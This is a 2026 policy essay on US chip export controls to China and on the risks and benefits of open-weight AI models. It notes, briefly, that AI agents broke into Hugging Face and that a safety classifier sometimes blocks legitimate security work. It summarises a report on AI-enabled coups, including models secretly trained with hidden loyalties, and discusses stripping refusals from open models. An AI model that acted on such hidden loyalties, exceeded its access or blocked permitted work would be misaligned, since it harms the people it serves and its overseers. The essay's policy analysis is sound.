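The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, extended those restrictions a year later, and issued the worldwide Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy no advanced chips. A country in the large middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.

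The middle group included Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Smith's exception fits a ban on sales to a military rival much better than it fits a quota for Switzerland. The rule's defenders could reply that chips sold to third countries were reaching China, but the quota also limited buyers nobody suspected of smuggling. Reason quotes a critic who called the limits "byzantine".

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 but left the underlying legal powers intact, and that officials used those powers against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

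US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip, which has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, to comply with the controls, according to American Action Forum's *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China*. The administration blocked sales of the H20 in April on security grounds, then allowed them in July, largely because of trade negotiations. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December President Trump approved the H200, which has about the same computing power as the H100 and so six or seven times that of the H20.

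The export-control bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, set conditions for H200 sales. The bureau would consider each licence application individually instead of presuming refusal. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and exporters had to certify that American customers would not wait longer as a result. This time the government took its share through the 25 per cent tariff.

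These payments are the best evidence for the claim that licences become bargaining tools. A payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less dangerous to national security, and if the chip poses no danger, the government has no security reason to require a licence. In *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, the trade expert William Reinsch calls the system "pay to play". The Tax Policy Center says the 15 per cent payment amounts to an export tax, which appears to be unconstitutional.

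Carnegie's analysts see some bargaining as legitimate. They suggest that Washington offer the Gulf states chips if those states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. Unlike taking a share of Nvidia's revenue, this would serve the purpose of the controls. But they warn that the government lacks the staff to negotiate dozens of such deals and decide thousands of licence applications.

They also predicted in May 2025 that if Washington put controls on Southeast Asia's smuggling centres, smugglers would move on, perhaps to India or Latin America, and force further rounds of controls. The rule of November 2026 added four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that qualifying buyers in these five countries do not need a licence if they are headquartered in the United States. American companies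 may be easier to police, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over Malaysian and Brazilian competitors.

The rule's limits on renting out computing power reversed the government's earlier advice. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had said that selling computing as a service was outside the export regulations, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

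### What the rules have cost

China once accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the 2025 restrictions led the company to record a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, estimated that the Chinese market could reach about $50 billion in the coming years (The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*).

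Yet Nvidia's total revenue grew by 73 per cent in the quarter it reported in February 2026, before it had earned anything from H200 sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue, because customers were already waiting for more chips than the company could supply (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

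The earlier example shows how she could be right. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes and the next customer will pay $29,000, losing the Chinese buyer costs Nvidia $1,000 rather than $20,000, though the Chinese buyer still loses out. Nvidia's loss would rise sharply if demand elsewhere fell, so the free traders' argument is stronger for the long run than for 2026.

The evidence on research also gives critics little support so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign the controls had hindered innovation at the affected firms, whose research spending and patent filings rose. The controls may still have done harm, since the firms might have spent even more without them.

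### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies get their computing power mainly from chips bought legally, chips made in China, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One ChinaTalk analyst added up the supply from all four sources, and another estimated how much China's AI companies would need for their work. The second method involved much more guesswork, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

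Smuggled chips make up a large part of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The low end is close to what indictments and press investigations already document. The median would be about a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's count, or a quarter by ChinaTalk's, which includes rented capacity. CNAS (2025) gave an earlier median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

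China's own production is harder to judge. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, made two million AI chips in 2026, they would have about 4 per cent of the combined computing power of Nvidia's output. That share would fall to 2 per cent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by contrast, estimates that China's largest chip manufacturer could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips. But a finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to produce in quantity, and phone chips compete for the same factory capacity.

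These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that full access to Nvidia's chips would give Chinese companies about five times as much computing power as Huawei could supply in 2026, even on the Council's generous assumption. This assumes they would buy a fifth of Nvidia's output, matching their old share of its data-centre revenue. The estimate is too high if Beijing would have limited the purchases anyway.

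By May 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any because the companies held back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips had to pass through the United States for Washington to collect its 25 per cent fee on the sales. The fee may therefore have helped to prevent those sales.

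Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, though it did not say how many were H200s. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November without giving a reason. About 600,000 of them were then in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Even at $20,000 each, these would be worth $12 billion, so most of them cannot be part of the $2.4 billion in sales.

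An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so Beijing was keeping out nearly as much computing power as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Its refusal supports CNAS (2025), which had argued that selling China chips would not create lasting dependence because China intended to replace foreign suppliers long before Washington restricted them. But critics of the controls can reply that Beijing learned from years of American bans not to rely on Nvidia, which would also explain the refusal.

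### What the gap between models can show

Critics often cite DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to the best American models in January 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek, which relied on better memory management and synthetic data.

DeepSeek is an imperfect test of the export controls, however. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that DeepSeek trained R1 and its predecessor V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Washington didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. R1 shows that the first rules were too loose to stop a skilled company, that skill can make up for weaker chips, or both.

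Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That figure does not show whether the controls work, because nobody knows what the gap would have been without them. If it would have been three months, the controls have lengthened the American lead by four, and if it would have been seven, they have made no difference. The controls could also have shortened the lead by pushing Chinese companies to learn to do more with less computing power. If the gap would otherwise have been ten months, they have shortened it by three.

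A country also needs chips to run its models. If its best model is nearly as good as its rival's but it has far fewer chips, it can run fewer copies, whether for customer service or for hacking. Test scores don't measure this effect.

The November rule may allow a useful comparison between Chinese developers, because some rent a lot of computing power abroad and others rent little. If the heavy renters had kept pace with the others before the rule and fell behind afterwards, that would be good evidence that the rule works. Researchers would need to allow for smuggling and for any domestic chips that Beijing gave the affected companies. They would also have to count any Chinese chip production that the rule encouraged, since it could cancel the benefit later. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* argues that the debate has mostly lacked this kind of economic analysis, including tools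 for studying how buyers get round a rule.

### Disagreements within each camp

Free-market advocates disagree about chip export controls. The economist Stephen Moore, in *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside* (Moore, 2026), objects to officials managing the semiconductor trade at all. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, opposed a bill to restrict high-end exports. Sobolik (2026) replied that Chilson had ignored the trade-off between security and commerce with an adversary. Boudreaux is undecided. The Wall Street Journal's editors, who usually favour free trade, oppose selling the H200 to China. A Washington Post editorial (2025) also treated the chip sales as a real threat, while ridiculing the president for calling the trade deficit a threat.

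The argument from rights doesn't settle the matter either. Few libertarians think anyone has a right to arm an aggressor, but they can disagree about whether selling chips to a civilian company in Shenzhen counts as doing so. They agree more easily in opposing rules that favour American buyers. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) attacked a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, and the January 2026 rule has a similar condition.

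Some security analysts also want looser rules. Carnegie's paper proposed moving India, Israel, Poland and the whole European Union closer to the treatment that the Diffusion Rule gave America's favoured allies, but also cutting the number of chips that a company in the middle group could buy without a licence from about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year to 300. *Export Controls*, from the Washington foreign-policy think tank CSIS, argues against further limits on the H200, saying that its export hardly affects the supply of newer chips to Americans. It also warns against using a security tool to direct companies' business.

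The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives the main reason for caution about the H200, which is that an older chip is not necessarily harmless. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended loosening the controls on the assumption that AI progress had levelled off. The hacking skills AI agents showed in 2026 make that assumption hard to maintain and, by the article's own reasoning, strengthen the case for keeping the controls.

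## Do limits on open models concentrate power or contain danger?

Chip export controls cannot stop anyone from running a model that somebody else has already trained and published. This is why critics of AI controls value open-weight models and supporters of limits fear them. Even if courts held that weights are not speech, Congress would still have to decide whether restricting their publication does more good than harm.

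### What people gain from holding the weights

When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers lost both models in a single evening. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept its model, and would also have avoided milder interruptions, such as a developer retiring an old version.

Open weights also let people share the cost of training. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander's defence of Plan A, the most recent open models cost more than $100 million each to train. Start-ups and universities that could never afford to train such a model can download one and adapt it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia and Meta also signed in July, compares this with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The signatories expect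 open models to create competition among cloud and chip companies as well as among developers.

More than 200 organisations have signed the letter. They include Hugging Face and the volunteer-founded EleutherAI, but also OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed and publish weaker ones. Many signatories have a financial interest, because a cloud company can rent out an open model that it did not pay to train.

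The signatories also argue that network defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. It also cites a critic who thinks the defensive benefit is overstated. Defenders can often use a hosted model instead. Open weights help them most when a hosted model's filters block legitimate security work, as Fable's new classifier sometimes does, or when defenders cannot send confidential data to another company.

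Critics also compare open models with strong encryption, which protects even people who never think about it. If only dissidents and criminals encrypted their messages, the police could treat encryption itself as suspicious. Because millions of ordinary people use encryption, using it reveals little about any one of them. People who don't use it can still switch to it if they come to distrust their provider.

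The first half of this comparison does not yet fit AI, since few people run models at home and those who do stand out. The second half fits better, because small hosting companies already run open models for customers who want privacy, so a user can leave a large provider without buying hardware. That option limits how badly the large provider can treat the customers who stay.

### Why a release is hard to correct

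In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the controls that a host has. Other people can then change the model, including what it refuses to do, and run it where nobody can monitor its use. The signatories of the July letter concede that modified versions are hard to trace.

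If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, for example, people could have kept using the original version regardless of any classifier the company added or any order the Commerce Department issued.

A developer who holds back a harmless model can publish it a few months later, and users lose those months of benefit, but publishing a dangerous model cannot be undone. That is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, provided that somebody later reconsiders the decision. Libertarians doubt that officials would reconsider, because governments often keep powers they took temporarily.

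*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, emphasises that developers also have choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For example, a developer could offer a hosted version first and publish the weights after defenders had used the model to find and fix flaws in their software. A law could require this delay only for models that failed a test for a particular danger. Researchers would lose some time, but older and safer models would stay open.

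### How far behind open models are

A delay is useful only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, so both sides cite estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI made a general estimate using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for measurement error, it counted the leading model as not clearly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated samples of the test data.

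The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out five months before Kimi.

Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models.

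AISI tested only hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from puzzles that a data analyst might solve to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. It also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the network it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so that test does not show how the models would do against a company that was actively defending itself.

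The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2 in July. In October, Epoch AI published a cyber estimate for that model's successor, GLM-5.3, which it lists in *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months; 6 on a stricter test |
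| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. It narrowed in AISI's hacking tests, which had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

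### What a release adds to the danger

The relevant danger in deciding whether to publish a model is its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. Someone planning an attack may already have search engines, textbooks, older open models and hosted models with imperfect safeguards. If those would serve just as well, the new release adds almost no danger.

The lag measures how long an ability stays behind a host's safeguards, but not how much harm follows once the ability is freely available. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards.

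A short lag between closed and open models helps both sides. Critics can say that an American ban would contain very little if Chinese companies published equally good models a few months later. Supporters can reply that the most dangerous abilities of today's closed models will soon be beyond anyone's control, so governments should agree on limits quickly. Alexander notes that most open models are Chinese. He thinks an American ban on hosting them would not be very effective, whereas a Chinese ban on producing them would be.

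Judging each release only by what it adds can also hide a growing danger. If five releases in a row each raised the risk of a serious attack by 10 per cent, each increase would look minor, but together they would raise the risk by 61 per cent. Regulators would need to compare each new model with models from a fixed earlier date as well as with the most recent ones.

In an experiment from late October, the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. This is good evidence that an open model can do dangerous work cheaply. Estimating the marginal risk would also require knowing what the same attacks would cost with a hosted model or a skilled human, and how much faster the browser's developers could deliver their fixes.

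### The trial with novices

The evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff gave no technical instruction, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

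The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily have arisen by chance (*P* = 0.759).

The other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also generally got further through the procedures. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis combining all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

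The trial could have missed a large effect, because so few people completed the central tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to do so. At the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

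The trial bears only indirectly on open weights. Its participants used closed models, such as OpenAI's o3 and, near the end, GPT-5, but without the safety classifiers, so their access was closer to having an open model than the public's was. By April 2026, open models had overtaken GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. If they also caught up in biology, the trial shows roughly what an open model from spring 2026 could do for a novice who used it as these participants did. It cannot show what later models could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

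The trial also measured only one part of the risk. The expected number of successful attacks depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed. If a release made success 1.4 times as likely and led three times as many people to try, it would multiply the expected number of successes by 4.2. Nobody in the trial had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police, and each of those steps might be harder than the ones Hong and colleagues tested. AI might also help a trained biologist much more or much less than it helps an undergraduate.

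### If a few companies hold the strongest models

Someone who accepts all these dangers can still oppose limits on open models, because the alternative may be to leave the strongest models with a few companies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the worst outcome of that arrangement in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize a state:

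- **Obedient replacements.** Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an illegal order. A ruler who replaced them with AI systems loyal to him would no longer need their consent.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve him, and the army or the civil service might later adopt it.
- **Exclusive access.** A company's leaders or a few officials could have AI that was far better at hacking, planning or weapons design than anything their opponents had.

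Open weights are the best remedy for exclusive access, because opponents could run a similar model themselves. They only partly remedy hidden loyalties, because outsiders could examine the model but nobody can yet reliably detect such a loyalty. They would hardly help against a ruler with an obedient robot army, because having the same software would not make the ruler's opponents much stronger. Equal access to a model also does not help much without the chips to run it.

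Publishing weights would weaken another protection that Davidson and his co-authors recommend, building models that refuse to help with a coup, because developers can't enforce that refusal on a copy that a plotter has altered. They suggest sharing powerful systems among several independent bodies that can watch one another. A legislature, the courts and rival companies could have access to the strongest model without any of them publishing it. This would do less for ordinary users, who would have to trust those bodies to act for them.

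The speed of AI progress determines how close the present arrangement is to such a coup. A lead of four to seven months over open models has not let any company dominate a government so far, and in June 2026 the government plainly dominated Anthropic. The same lead could be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. Alexander expects that, without regulation, one company will probably win the race. Its government might then merge with it or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government.

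### Plan A's substitute for open weights

Plan A says it is designed to spread power, even though it would ban new open-weight models. Because companies would have to publish their research, any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. Smaller countries would receive a share of computing power for joining the agreement. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's computing power.

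This would protect customers against a single dominant company, because if one provider cut somebody off, nine others could offer something similar. It would protect them much less if all ten companies followed the same instructions from governments. A researcher with one server would also lose more than a large company. She can run a model whose weights she has downloaded, but if training a model costs $10 billion in 2030, as Alexander imagines, she could not afford to train one from the published research.

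People who study AI systems disagree about whether releasing a model's weights or its training code and data reveals more. The plan's creators argue that training code and data are easier to audit than weights, which nobody can read. One critic replied that many more existing techniques for examining a model require only its weights. The creators acknowledge that most of the training data would be in a database that outsiders could search only through AI auditors.

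Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but suggests that the loss may be small, because even without a ban, companies might stop giving away models that cost $10 billion to train. But the ban can prevent harm only if some company or government would otherwise publish such a model, and in that case users would lose access to it.

### Could governments drop the protections?

Alexander also raises the objection that worries many libertarians most, which is that a government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open weights, and leave out the parts that spread it, such as the duty to publish research. One critic extends this to any plan that asks powerful people to limit themselves, arguing that there is always a similar plan without the limits and that the people in charge would usually prefer it.

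The creators reply that every rival plan has the same weakness, and they are partly right. A company that voluntarily promises to share its models can break that promise without a legislature's approval. Power can also be more or less concentrated, and several governments that can inspect one another are less dangerous than one ruler nobody can inspect.

However, the protections that libertarians value most, public research and private conversations, would be the easiest parts of the plan to drop. Washington and Beijing would each want to see the other's research, so both would have a reason to keep sharing it, but neither would need to make it public. The Netherlands and Taiwan might be able to insist on their share of computing power, because they supply the machines and chips that everyone else needs, but chatbot users have no comparable leverage to protect their privacy.

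Legislators could make a publication requirement somewhat harder to drop by writing a statute under which the ban on open weights lapses automatically if companies stop publishing their research. A later Congress could remove that clause, but only by a public vote.

Congress could also leave out the ban, which Plan A's creators do not consider essential. One of them expects that without the ban, terrorists would eventually use open models to engineer pandemics, but hopes that better defences, like those Vitalik Buterin proposes, would prevent the worst outcomes. A libertarian who shares that hope could support the plan's inspections and published research while opposing its ban.

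A future government could undo all these legal protections, for example by repealing a privacy law or closing a research database, but it could not collect every copy of a model that people had already downloaded. This makes a dangerous release hard to correct, but it also makes a harmless one a safeguard against future governments. Older models lose much of this value as newer ones improve, so the safeguard lasts only if somebody keeps publishing the weights of new ones.

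### Evidence that would help each side

In 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, proposed settling some of this with evidence. The government would monitor the risks and benefits of open models, including the gap between open and closed ones, and compare its findings with thresholds set in advance. Fixing the thresholds first would make it harder for officials to ban a model because of a frightening news story and for companies to explain away every warning.

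A larger biology trial would be among the most useful evidence. It could compare people using the internet alone, a hosted model with safeguards, and a current open model. Similar results in the last two groups would suggest that open publication adds little, while much better results with the open model would strengthen the case for limits. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

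Cyberattacks should provide evidence sooner, because open models are likely to match Mythos soon. Alexander estimated in summer 2026 that this would take 6 to 12 months. Critics would have a much better case if defenders fixed most serious flaws before then and hacking losses did not rise afterwards. Supporters of limits would have a better case if investigators repeatedly traced damaging attacks to open models after hosted ones had refused to help.

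The behaviour of governments and companies will be better evidence than test scores of whether limits on open models concentrate power. Critics' fears would gain support if a government banned open weights without requiring companies to share their research, or if companies hosting models began cutting off political opponents. Those fears would weaken if many companies stayed close to the frontier and courts stopped officials from choosing who could use the companies' models.

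A longer lag between closed and open models reduces one danger but increases the other, so the length of the lag will not settle the dispute. If open models fell three years behind, defenders would have more time to prepare, but the owners of closed models would have a much greater advantage over everyone else. If open models caught up completely, nobody could monopolise the strongest AI, but it would also be impossible to withdraw.
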